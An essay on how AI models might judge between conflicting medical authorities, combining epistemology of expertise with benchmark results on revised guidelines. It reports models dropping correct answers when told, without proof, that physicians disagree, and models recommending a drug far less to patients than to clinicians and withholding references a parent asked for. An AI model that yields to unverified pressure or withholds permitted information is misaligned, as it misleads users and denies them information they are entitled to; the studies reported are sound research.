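Few parents will read 40 studies of vaccines and autism. They have to choose between the CDC and the AAP without being able to judge the research, and a model that only passes on official positions is in much the same situation. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether somebody who remains a novice can ever have good reason to believe one expert over another. He thought so, but admitted that novices often have very little evidence for choosing.

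### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use. A model can check some of them much better than a parent can.

| Evidence | What a novice can look for | What a model can check |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether one expert answers the other's points and gets no answer back | A good deal, if both sides publish their reasons |
| Agreement from other experts | How many experts take each side | The numbers easily, but their independence only with difficulty |
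| Appraisals of the experts | Qualifications, and what others in the field think of them | Credentials and published reviews, if it can search |
| Interests and biases | Who pays or appoints the expert | Declared interests, but not private pressure |
| Track record | Whether earlier claims turned out to be right | Past advice, where later events settled the question |

Novices can seldom assess an expert's argument directly, because most of its premises are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. A novice may still notice that one of two experts rebuts every objection while the other never does, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. A model can rely less on such impressions. For example, the CDC makes a fair point in its new text about vaccines other than MMR,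 and a model can look for later studies that addressed it.

Interests can bias even sincere experts. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Interests are a reason for caution about both sides of the vaccine dispute, since the AAP accepts donations from manufacturers and Kennedy ordered the CDC's change himself. A bias that a whole profession shares is harder to detect. In 1960, a novice would have learned very little by checking one psychoanalyst's view of homosexuality against another's.

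Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Novices can check an expert's old claims once the answers become public. For example, in 2000 only an astronomer could say whether people in Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. The LEAP trial let anyone check the AAP's 2000 advice on peanuts, and the AAP did badly. But few medical claims become this easy to check, and a parent can't observe a small change in the risk of autism, for instance.

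A track record also belongs to the people and procedures that earned it. Debra Houry said the CDC's scientists had no part in the new autism statement. If she is right, a model that trusts the statement because of the agency's past work is crediting the people who wrote it for work that others did.

### When a change of mind is evidence

A reversal can make an authority more credible. *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing* (Woodard, 2025) argues that people who have genuinely changed their minds have usually reconsidered the question, and may have found new evidence or corrected a mistake. Their change of mind therefore gives others a reason to reconsider, even before hearing the arguments. The physicist Richard Muller, an example in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* (Bennington, 2020), was sceptical about climate change before concluding that it was real and that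 humans were the main cause. His earlier scepticism gives his conclusion extra weight.

Woodard would first ask whether the person really changed their mind, and then whether evidence was the reason. She gives the doubtful case of Kennedy, who had criticised vaccines for years but declared his support for the polio vaccine at his 2025 confirmation hearings, in a way that seemed designed to win senators' votes. A change that loses somebody money or harms their reputation is more convincing, because self-interest is less likely to explain it. Bennington looks for similar signs, but adds that some experts enjoy the attention an unpopular view brings.

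These tests are harder to apply to an institution. Woodard, following the philosopher Annette Baier, treats a change of mind as correcting one's own earlier judgement, but an institution can change its position without anyone doing that. Kennedy had replaced every member of ACIP before it changed its recommendations in 2025, so the experts behind the old ones hadn't reconsidered them. In effect, two groups with the same name disagreed, and a model has no reason to prefer the later group just because it came later.

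The peanut reversal looks much better on these tests, because it followed a randomised trial that critics could read. The removal of homosexuality from the DSM is a mixed case. The protests might have been a reason to distrust the motives for it, but people could test Spitzer's argument.

### Should an authority's view replace your own reasons?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives authorities a much stronger role, adapting Raz's account of practical authority to belief. If you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing someone than by working a question out yourself, then that person's belief is a reason for you to share it, and this reason "replaces my other reasons" instead of merely adding to them. Philosophers call this preemption. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her 2012 book, she also holds that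 the reason doesn't depend on what the authority believes. If the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had the same reason to believe the opposite, which is exactly how a model works under a named-authority rule.

Zagzebski's main argument is based on track records. If a doctor is right about rashes more often than you are, overruling her means relying on your own judgment, which is wrong more often. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

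In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Jennifer Lackey (2018) objects that preemption leaves no way to notice when an authority goes wrong. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as a moral authority, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. Everything else she knows about women makes this claim outrageous, but preemption requires her to set that knowledge aside. Preemption also gives her no way to choose between two authorities who contradict each other, because she would have to weigh the evidence for each. If she eventually stops trusting the pastor, she may have gathered little evidence of her own.

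Lackey thinks the track-record argument fails too, because a person could do better by following the authority except when they know it is wrong. She would treat experts as advisers, the way jurors weigh an expert witness's opinion with the rest of the evidence rather than simply adopting it.

An adviser must also be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a competent colleague. The diagnosis is correct, but she hasn't seen the test results and can't explain it. Lackey concludes that she shouldn't assert it as an expert. A model that could report the CDC's position but none of the studies behind it would be no better able to explain that position to a parent who asked.

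Zagzebski replies that an authority who makes an outrageous claim stops being an authority for you. If your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you would trust your own belief that this was a bad idea more than you trusted the doctor. Lackey answers that this is simply weighing the evidence, which preemption was supposed to rule out.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, also rejects Zagzebski's reply but defends a narrower kind of preemption. An expert's judgement replaces only your reasons from within the expert's own field, because she has probably considered them already and assessed them better. Even then, it replaces them only if you have no reason to think any of the following:

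- You have relevant evidence that the expert hasn't considered.
- The expert is relying on something outside her field.
- The evidence allows more than one reasonable conclusion.

You can always judge an authority's advice using logic, what you know from other fields and the opinions of other experts. For example, a patient told to take 4,000 pills an hour can reject the advice without any medical reasoning, because nearly everyone who has heard of doctors knows that they don't prescribe that many.

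This version handles the CDC's autism page well, because a model can find evidence that the AAP and most other experts disagree with the page and that a politician ordered the change. But Grundmann accepts that a patient in an isolated community, with no access to other medical opinion, would be rational to believe the doctor about the pills. He thinks this is tolerable because many true expert claims also sound absurd to laypeople. A chatbot that can consult only government sources, as the White House promised for America.gov, is uncomfortably similar to that patient.

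Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, thinks preemption may be right for someone who knows nothing about a subject and has found a highly reliable authority, but he rejects it as a general rule. A model that can search widely would usually reach the same answer on Lackey's view as on Grundmann's, since both allow it to consider other experts. The two views differ over whether the model may also use its own reading of the medical evidence.

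### How far should one announcement change a belief?

If a model treats an authority's statement as evidence, as Lackey recommends, it can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much the statement should count. The model starts with the probability that a claim is true before the authority makes its statement (the prior). It then considers how likely the authority would be to make that statement if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false (the likelihoods). From these it calculates the probability that the claim is true given the statement (the posterior).

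posterior = (prior × chance if true) / (prior × chance if true + (1 − prior) × chance if false)

Suppose somebody claims that a drug causes a disease, and the prior for this link is 1%. A sound health body would announce a link 90% of the time if it were real and 2% of the time if it weren't. (All the numbers here are invented.) After an announcement:

posterior = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.009 / 0.0288 = 0.3125, or about 31%

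Out of 10,000 claims like this one, 100 would be true and the body would announce 90 of them. It would also announce 198 of the 9,900 false ones, so even though the body is reliable, only 90 of its 288 announcements would be correct.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that politicians have captured the body and it would announce a link 90% of the time whatever the evidence. There is a 20% chance that it is still sound. The likelihoods become:

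chance if true = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.90

chance if false = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.724

posterior = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.99 × 0.724) = 0.009 / 0.7258 = 0.0124, or about 1.2%

The announcement has barely moved the probability from 1%, because the body would probably have made it anyway. The ratio of the two likelihoods, which measures the strength of the evidence, was 45 for the sound body (0.90 / 0.02) but is only about 1.24 for this one.

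Even a 10% suspicion of capture makes a large difference. The chance of a false announcement is then 0.108, and the posterior is about 8%. The announcement also raises the probability of capture from 10% to about 78%, because a captured body is much more likely to announce a link that probably isn't real. This answers part of Lackey's worry about how anyone could notice that an authority has gone wrong, since an unlikely claim is itself some evidence against the body that makes it.

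A model could misuse this reasoning to dismiss every surprising correction, so the source of its prior matters a great deal. Before the LEAP trial, a model that took its prior from the AAP's original advice might have put the chance that eating peanuts early prevents allergy at 1%. The comparison of Jewish children in Britain and Israel justified a much higher figure. With a prior of 30%, the sound body's announcement would have raised the probability to about 95%. A model can also assess a published trial separately from the announcement, which helps when it doubts the body but has no reason to doubt the researchers.

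### How many authorities agree, and how many are copying?

It seems natural to settle a dispute between authorities by counting them. Suppose five bodies answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so that one body's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048
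- Exactly four: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
- All five: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277

If five medical bodies are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If one of them copies another, that falls to about 90%. If two copy the same body, those three always form a majority, so the figure falls to 80%, the same as if all four others had copied it.

Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand disciples add no evidence beyond the guru's opinion. Goldman shows that this is also true of a follower who agrees with the guru only some of the time, if the follower is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right. A second expert adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. She could do this by running her own study or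 by checking the first expert's reasons for flaws.

A model can easily miss that several of its search results copy the same source. Twenty websites that repeat the CDC's autism statement count as one source, and so do several federal agencies that follow the same health secretary's orders. The studies that found no link between vaccines and autism are much more independent, because researchers in seven countries carried them out on different children.

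The defenders of the older vaccine schedule are less independent than they look, because much of the agreement between the AAP and California comes from the old ACIP's work. The AAP's support is still some evidence for the schedule, since its own specialists could have spotted a mistake, but a model shouldn't treat the AAP, California and the restored CDC schedule as three separate findings.

### Should a well-informed model still defer?

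Jäger points out that an authority can lose its competence, and that a layperson can gain enough competence to take over. Current models have learned from far more medical writing than any doctor could read, and may well be better informed than many doctors on questions with a large published literature. Goldman's novices have to judge experts by indirect signs because they lack the time or ability to become experts themselves. Experts judge one another partly by their own knowledge of the subject, and a model that can follow the research could presumably do the same.

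Under Raz's test, a model should rely on its own judgement wherever that is more reliable than the authority's. Grundmann's argument for preemption is also weaker here, because he assumes that the expert has considered all the layperson's evidence, and a model with search may have read a trial published after a guideline panel finished its work.

But a model that is better informed than a family doctor may still be less informed than a guideline panel, whose members may have treated thousands of patients and seen unpublished data. Goldman distinguishes questions about a subject itself from questions about the state of the evidence and what researchers think of it. A model could be excellent on the state of the evidence and still be a poor judge of what a doctor should do when the evidence is thin. A new model also has little track record of overruling medical authorities and turning out to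 be right. Its errors in tests, which the next section describes, are another reason for caution.

The scale of a model's use is another reason. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 10% chance of getting a question wrong, independently of one another, while a model that serves all their patients has a 5% chance. Over many questions, the model would give half as many wrong answers as the doctors. But on any one question, about 100 of the doctors would be wrong, and a patient who asked a second doctor would probably get the right answer. When the model is wrong, all the patients may get the same wrong answer, and asking it again won't help much.

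Consulting a second model may not help much either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

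Copies of a single model are even less useful as a check. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. None of these experiments tested whether models make the same mistakes when they overrule a medical authority, but the results make it risky to assume that those mistakes would cancel out.

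Models will share errors whether they all defer to one agency or all rely on the same judgement of their own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that applies to both cases. A shared scoring method can look like the best choice to each person who uses it and still produce worse results overall than separate, less precise judgements. Official advice is at least published, so critics can challenge it, as the AAP did when it took the government to court over the vaccine schedule. The judgements a model makes in millions of private conversations are harder to challenge.

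Giving everyone the same advice can also hide evidence that the advice is wrong. Researchers noticed the difference in peanut allergy between Jewish children in Britain and Israel because families in the two countries fed their babies differently. If every parent in both countries had followed the same chatbot's advice, that difference might never have appeared, whether the chatbot deferred to the AAP or relied on its own judgement.

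A model's competence therefore justifies describing the evidence more than it justifies issuing its own recommendations. The model can tell a parent that the CDC's statement conflicts with the 2019 Danish study of the MMR vaccine, and the parent or her doctor can look the study up. If the model devised a new vaccine schedule to improve on both the CDC's and the AAP's, she would have no comparable way to check the schedule, and nobody would have tested it on children.

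## How do current models handle revised guidance and claims of authority?

To follow a guideline panel, a model has to notice when the panel changes its advice and update its answers to match. Current models nearly always notice when given the new text, but they often leave out part of the change or get a detail wrong. Some also drop a correct answer when a user claims that doctors disagree with it.

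### Applying a revision

The most detailed test of whether models keep up with revised medical guidance is ChronoEvo, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) introduced in October 2026 in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. It contains 1,709 changes in recommendations between older and newer versions of the same clinical guidelines. Some changes add or remove a recommendation, while others alter a dose, a threshold, the group of patients or the strength of a recommendation.

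Models answered under three conditions. In the first, they got the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. In the second, they got only the earlier recommendation, and in the third they got neither and relied on their training. The main results come from the first condition, which should be the easiest because the model doesn't have to remember or find anything.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then graded whether each answer recognised the revision, was clinically correct and applied the revision in full. For example, an answer that recommends giving babies peanuts early but omits the exception for babies who are already allergic recognises the revision but doesn't apply it in full.

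Six of the 14 models scored as follows with the updated evidence in front of them:

| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully applied the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

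OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model in the test. It recognised almost every revision but fully applied only about four in five, and about one in twelve of its answers was clinically wrong. Bigger models did better on every measure, but the gap between recognising a revision and fully applying it narrowed only slightly. It was 32.3 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 30.8 for Qwen3-32B, which is eight times the size. Medical training didn't close the gap either, since MedGemma, Google's medical model, did slightly worse than a general model of similar size.

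An answer can fall short of "fully applied" without harming anyone. Models were less likely to meet this standard when the new recommendation was long, which suggests that the score partly measures thoroughness. To check how much this mattered, two clinicians graded 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found 144 that didn't fully apply the revision. They judged 61 of those clinically wrong and the other 83 incomplete but acceptable. Typical faults included a missing qualification, the wrong strength of recommendation and advice for the wrong group of patients.

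GPT-5 also extracted and verified the revisions that it later graded answers against, so its own mistakes could have affected the results at several stages. This is less worrying because the clinicians graded a little more strictly than GPT-5, counting 52% of the answers as complete where it counted 57%. But both clinicians were surgeons, and the sample included extra cases of certain kinds, so the exact percentages don't apply to medicine in general.

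### Why replaced advice lingers

Models sometimes repeat old advice because it is in the text they are given. In ChronoEvo, 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept some outdated content. The rate was 10.7% when the guideline panel had changed only the strength or certainty of a recommendation, and 3.0% when it had added a new one. This makes sense because changing "doctors should offer this drug" to "doctors may consider this drug" leaves the drug and the patients the same, so the old sentence still looks almost right.

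The researchers then told Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over older guidance. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, and clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully applied the revision went from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling a model to prefer the latest guidance is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't make the model work through all the implications of a change.

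A model that answers from memory may give a recommendation that has since been superseded. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* tested this in May 2026 with TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed. Each question offers the current recommendation, a superseded one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the superseded one 15% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, chose the superseded one 25% of the time.

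Models' accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, even among guidelines that appeared well before training ended. The end of training can't be the only cause, because accuracy would then have stayed level up to that date and dropped suddenly after it. A likely reason is that older guidelines were repeated more often in the training data.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) provides some direct evidence for this explanation. The researchers searched the publicly available training text of OLMo 2 for the titles of Cochrane reviews, which gather and assess the research on medical questions. Titles of earlier reviews appeared more often than titles of recent ones. The explanation predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that repetition caused the errors.

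A model's memory therefore works rather like a fixed-content rule with no date on it, and it favours whatever authorities said for longest.

Models answer questions about superseded medical advice poorly. In TempoMed-Bench, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate about what a guideline from a particular earlier year had recommended as they were about current guidelines. Their answers also switched back and forth between neighbouring years for no medical reason. A mother who asks whether her paediatrician followed the guidelines in 2003 could easily get an answer that mixes two periods.

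Search tools help models only modestly, and a search can find a guideline without finding its latest version. When the researchers gave models two popular sets of search tools for medical research, the results ranged from about 3% worse to 14% better.

Two datasets from 2025 offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Vladika and colleagues built one of them, MedChangeQA, from 512 questions on which Cochrane reviewers had changed their conclusion. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, and a 2019 review found that they may help a little. Eight models gave the outdated conclusion 32% to 41% of the time, but random guessing among the three possible answers (supported, refuted or not enough information) would have done so about a third of the time. The models' explanations are better evidence,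 because they often cited reviews that were many years old.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the other dataset, DriftMedQA, for *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They took 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes and wrote an "outdated" version of each by hand. GPT-4o endorsed about 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only about 40% of the outdated ones. Since the researchers had invented the outdated versions, GPT-4o probably wasn't remembering them. It seems to have been too ready to agree with whatever medical advice it was shown, which is a different problem from remembering old guidance.

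### When doctors disagree with the model

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, measured this readiness to agree using 308 five-option questions about patients, which were about as hard as US medical licensing exams. When the model answered a question correctly, the researchers told it that one physician, three physicians or a hospital review committee disagreed, without giving any reason. They then repeated the experiment with an added statement that the current clinical guideline supported the model's original answer.

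The table gives the share of correct answers that each model dropped for a wrong one:

| Who disagreed | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Three physicians | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| Review committee | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |
| One physician, but guideline supports the model | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Three physicians, but guideline supports the model | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
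| Review committee, but guideline supports the model | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The models almost never abandoned a correct answer when one physician disagreed, but Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic, abandoned two in five when three did. A committee had more effect on GPT-4o. Three physicians changed GPT-4o's answer 9.7% of the time, and 22.0% of the time when the message also named a particular wrong answer.

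Giving way to three doctors isn't obviously a mistake. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, each doctor is right 75% of the time, they all judge independently, and anyone who errs is equally likely to pick any of the four wrong answers. The model picks A and all three doctors pick B. The chance of that happening is:

if B is right: 0.05 × 0.75³ = 0.0211

if A is right: 0.80 × 0.0625³ = 0.000195

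B is about 108 times as likely to be right, so a model that encountered three such doctors should switch. The accuracy figures are invented, but the conclusion would hold even if they were very different. The experiment includes only cases where the model began with the right answer, so it counts every switch as an error and doesn't measure how often three physicians would have corrected a model that was wrong.

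The main weakness is that the models read only a sentence claiming that three doctors disagreed. Anyone could have typed that sentence, and the models had no way to check it.

Telling the models that a guideline supported their original answer almost eliminated answer switching in all three, but none of them looked the guideline up or asked which one it was. In this experiment the statement always backed a correct answer, so it only helped. The experiment can't show whether the models were responding to the word "guideline" or to any support for what they had already said. Finding out would require telling them that a guideline supports the wrong answer.

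Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, did something close to this with five other models, all of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them). In 1.2 million trials, a user made a false medical claim, sometimes citing invented guidelines from an organisation that doesn't exist. The effect depended on when the user did it:

| What the user offered with the false claim | Gave in when the claim came with the question | Gave in when the claim came after a correct answer |
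|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented guidelines and expert consensus | 3.08% | 5.67% |

Fake guidelines made models more likely to accept a false claim that came with the question, but less likely to give in after they had already answered correctly. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they spent more of it assessing the invented evidence when it contradicted what they had just said. This may explain the difference, as models seem to check an authority more carefully when it contradicts them. That is sensible up to a point, but a false guideline cited in the first message gets less scrutiny, and a worried parent may well begin with "I read that the guidelines say...".

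In that study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B abandoned 14% of its correct answers when challenged, while GPT-OSS-120B abandoned fewer than 1%. GPT-OSS-120B also scored every trial, including its own, but its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters. Putting the correct answer into a model's instructions lowered the rate of abandonment after a challenge only from 7.8% to 6.3%. A model that retrieves the right text may therefore still abandon it when the user objects.

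Models also deferred more to higher-ranking sources. Ping and colleagues found that models gave in to 9.0% of challenges from users who said they were physicians and 5.1% of those from ordinary users. Zhu and colleagues included a physician's answer with the question. When GPT-4o would otherwise have answered differently, it adopted a medical student's answer 2.0% of the time and a specialist's 12.8% of the time. A specialist's answer should count for more, but the models also made more errors by following specialists.

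They treated track records in a similar way. When GPT-4o was told that a physician had been right in all nine previous cases and that it had been wrong in all nine, it accepted 59% of the physician's corrections of its wrong answers and dropped 12% of its correct answers. Goldman would approve of relying on a track record, but this one was only a claim in the prompt.

Explanations swayed GPT-4o more than titles did. A physician's wrong answer, given without an explanation, moved it off a correct one 3.8% of the time. A detailed but fabricated explanation from someone whose rank wasn't mentioned did so 31.2% of the time. A sound explanation corrected 93.5% of GPT-4o's mistakes. Making the model ignore explanations would therefore lose much more in the cases where it was wrong than it would gain elsewhere, so the model needs to get better at telling good arguments from plausible ones. GPT-4o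 is an old model, and newer ones may be better at this, but the researchers didn't report the same comparison for the other two models.

All three models were also influenced most by physicians from the United States. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 10.9% of the time when it came from an American physician and 8.4% when it came from a Cameroonian one. The difference is small, but a physician's country has no bearing on whether an answer is correct.

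### Which bodies models cite

Models favor American authorities much more strongly when they name bodies unprompted. In their November 2026 audit of mental health advice, Flathers and colleagues searched all 35,055 answers for the names of regulators, guideline bodies and public agencies. The search covered six jurisdictions, but the FDA appeared in 19.9% of answers and regulators from other countries in fewer than 0.1%.

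| Term in the answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| FDA | 19.9% |
| NICE | About 3% |
| "APA" | About 3% |
| American Psychiatric Association, spelled out | 0.5% |
| All other national regulators | Under 0.1% |

(Some uses of "APA" may refer to the American Psychological Association, a different body.)

Part of this comes from the audit's design. Every question came from an American account, in American English, with no country named, so the FDA was a reasonable guess. A user in Lyon who writes in French might get a different answer. But many people outside the United States write to chatbots in English without saying where they live, and they could get an answer about what the American regulator allows.

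When models mentioned the FDA, the next word was "approved" or "cleared" in nine cases out of ten, so they were mostly reporting a drug's or device's legal status, which isn't always deference. That is useful if the reader understands what the status means. Readers who take "FDA-approved" to mean "best for you" will make the same mistake that Kaul and Khurshid found in automated checks of drug questions, which used the label in place of the evidence.

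The models mentioned the FDA in 45% of answers about procedures and 30% of those about medication, but only 6% of those about psychotherapy, which the FDA doesn't regulate. In answers about psychotherapy, they rarely cited any official body. Instead, 47% of these answers called a therapy "evidence-based" and 26% called one the "gold standard". These phrases imply an authority's backing without naming a source the reader could look up. If a guideline panel later revised its recommendation on the therapy, the reader wouldn't know that the change affected the advice.

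The authorities that models referred people to also depended on who asked. NICE and "APA" each appeared in about 7% of answers to clinicians and under 1% of answers to patients and caregivers. The models recommended seeing a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians.

This can keep useful information from patients. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When models were simply asked what they would recommend, 92% of answers to clinicians suggested the drug, compared with 18% of answers to patients. Some of that gap may reflect the wording, because the clinician's version always named the diagnosis, while the patient's version often only described symptoms. Caution about a stimulant is also reasonable. But when researchers asked the models to score the drug, they rated it almost as highly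 for patients as for clinicians, so a poor rating of the drug doesn't explain why they suggested it to patients less often.

Models may mention few guidelines partly because they can't identify which one their advice comes from. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote a conversation around each of 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. Eight models recognised between 71% and 90% of the recommendations but could name the right guideline for only 4% to 30%. GPT-5 was the best at naming them. A model that recognises a recommendation but can't identify its source can't tell the user who issued it or when, and is unlikely to detect that the issuing body has withdrawn it.

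### Vaccine questions

Models generally do well on vaccine facts. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so current models would probably score higher.

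The gap between languages is less worrying than it looks because the questions in each language were mostly different. On 100 questions matched across the three languages, the two models the researchers tested did about equally well in each.

The models were best at correcting misconceptions, answering 93.0% of those questions correctly. They scored 82.5% on doses and recommendations and 76.4% on less familiar vaccines, such as the one for dengue. Of 150 wrong answers the researchers examined, about half gave a general statement where the question needed a specific rule. Others recommended two doses for people aged 15 and over who needed three, or failed to recognise that a pregnant woman shouldn't have a live vaccine. A chatbot that is very reliable on whether vaccines cause autism can therefore still give a parent the wrong date for the next dose.

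The evidence on autism is the same everywhere and has been stable for years, so a model can learn it well from training. Doses and eligibility depend on a schedule that an authority sets and revises, so a model has more to gain from looking up the current schedule.

Ross reports that in CHIBE's informal test, the questioner pressed ChatGPT for help in avoiding the measles vaccine. When asked how to justify refusing it to a doctor, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help prepare questions. It also found a practice in Philadelphia that accepts unvaccinated children. When asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks, it said it would separate papers on real side effects from those that later research had contradicted, but then listed none. ChatGPT resisted the pressure, but the vaccine has some documented side effects, and a parent who wanted to read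 about them was entitled to the references.

### Do chatbots spread vaccine myths?

KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse*, a poll of 2,480 American adults published in June 2026, seems at first to conflict with these results. It found that people who use AI chatbots for health information at least weekly are more likely than others to believe, or lean towards believing, false claims about vaccines. According to AInauten's *Frequent AI chatbot users more likely to believe anti-vaccine myths, poll finds*, the association remained after KFF controlled for age, education, race and political party.

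The poll doesn't show that chatbots caused the beliefs. Existing distrust of doctors may lead people to use chatbots. People who believe a myth may also ask about it more often, and they would count as weekly users even if the chatbot corrected them every week.

Other factors could also lead people both to use chatbots and to believe myths. KFF found that people without a health care provider they trust were also more likely to believe the myths, and the adjustments AInauten lists don't include having a trusted provider. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), an earlier poll, found that some people, particularly younger adults, consulted chatbots partly because they had trouble affording or getting care. Those people would also have fewer chances to hear a doctor answer a rumour. Frequent users of social media were more likely to believe the myths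 as well, and many people presumably use both social media and chatbots.

Chatbots may still do some harm. ChatGPT gave sound answers to direct questions in CHIBE's test, but a believer may ask leading ones, and the experiments on pressure show that some models give in when pressed. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, measure their beliefs before and after, and save the conversations.

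### An official body that contradicts the evidence

None of these studies tests what a model does when it reads an official statement that conflicts with the research. ChronoEvo treats the updated guideline as correct. If somebody added the CDC's new autism statement as a revision, a model would score well for adopting it and badly for keeping the old one. The vaccine benchmark takes its answers from both official guidance and published research, so it would need a new rule for questions where they disagree. In the persuasion experiments, the guideline always supported the correct answer.

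CHIBE's test involved the real conflict, but nobody gave ChatGPT the CDC's page and asked it to explain the difference, so it may not have had access to the new wording. Gounder's questions to America.gov can't show how a model would handle that conflict either, because that service is meant to use only government sources. Most of the larger experiments also ran without the instructions that developers give their consumer chatbots, and including those instructions could change the results in either direction.

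Researchers could fairly easily test directly whether a model defers to the CDC or relies on the studies. They could give it the CDC's autism page, the AAP's statement and summaries of the main studies, ask whether vaccines cause autism, then swap the names of the two bodies and ask again. A model that defers to the CDC would change its answer after the swap, while one that relies on the studies would change only which body it credits with each view. The researchers would also need a case like peanuts, where the official change was right and most older pages were wrong, because a model that ignored every new announcement would still do well on the autism question.

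## What do developers tell their models about medical authorities?

Developers usually give their models some guidance on evidence and official sources. Some publish it in a behaviour specification, a document that sets out how their models should act. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Both companies ask their models to base answers on evidence, but neither publishes a list of medical bodies for its models to trust.

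### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI announced the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and organised it around five values, including honesty and harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an older edition and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. None of the sixteen headings in his comparison concerns medicine or official sources. The health rules in the 27 October 2025 edition (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025) are therefore probably still a fair guide to what the company wants, though it may have reworded some of them.

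In the 2025 edition, OpenAI tells its models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, a model should generally describe the laws and the range of views without taking a side. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. A model following these rules would tell the parent plainly that vaccines don't cause autism.

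A model might interpret "reliable sources" to include the CDC because it is the national health agency, or to exclude the CDC's autism page because the studies contradict it. When there are several views, OpenAI wants the model to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but doesn't explain which should count for more when the two conflict. They usually agree, but in 1972 most psychiatrists accepted the psychoanalysts' view of homosexuality even though Hooker's evidence was better.

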